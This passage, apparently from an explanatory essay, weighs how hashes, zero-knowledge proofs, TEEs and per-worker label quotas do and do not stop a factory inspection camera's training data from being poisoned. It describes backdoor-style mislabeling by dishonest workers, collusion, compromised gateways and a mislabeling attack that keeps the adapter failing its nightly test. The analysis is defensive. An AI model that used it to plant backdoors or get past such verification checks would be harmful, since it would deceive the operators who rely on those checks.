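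The systems for proving training have the same gap. Jin and colleagues' method can detect a provider that alters the data after the client has hashed it, but it misses poison that was already in the data, because the hashes still match. A zero-knowledge proof would likewise confirm that the camera had learned from exactly the photographs in its record, even if some of them were poisoned.

The 5% limit reduces the damage. The worker can get borderline cracks accepted, but not cracks that version 8.1 recognises by a wide margin even when they carry the mark. However, the company can't calculate that margin for a mark it doesn't know about.

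It can also limit one person's influence. The system by Akgül and colleagues can prove that training kept to a quota for each category of data. The company could treat each worker as a category and accept no more than 100 of a night's 1,000 labels from any one of them. It could also require a second person to confirm each change from "cracked" to "sound", though two dishonest workers could still defeat that rule together.

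An intruder who controls the camera's operating system could replace photographs before the TEE hashes them, unless the TEE reads the image sensor directly. If the intruder takes over the gateway, they can approve false replays for every camera connected to it, so head office should rerun some of the replays itself. Returning to the baseline, version 8.1, would not help if that version was poisoned.

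An attacker can also exploit the safeguards by mislabeling enough photographs that the adapter fails its test every night and the camera never adapts to its production line. That is safer than a hidden backdoor, but a manager tired of false alarms might switch the test off.
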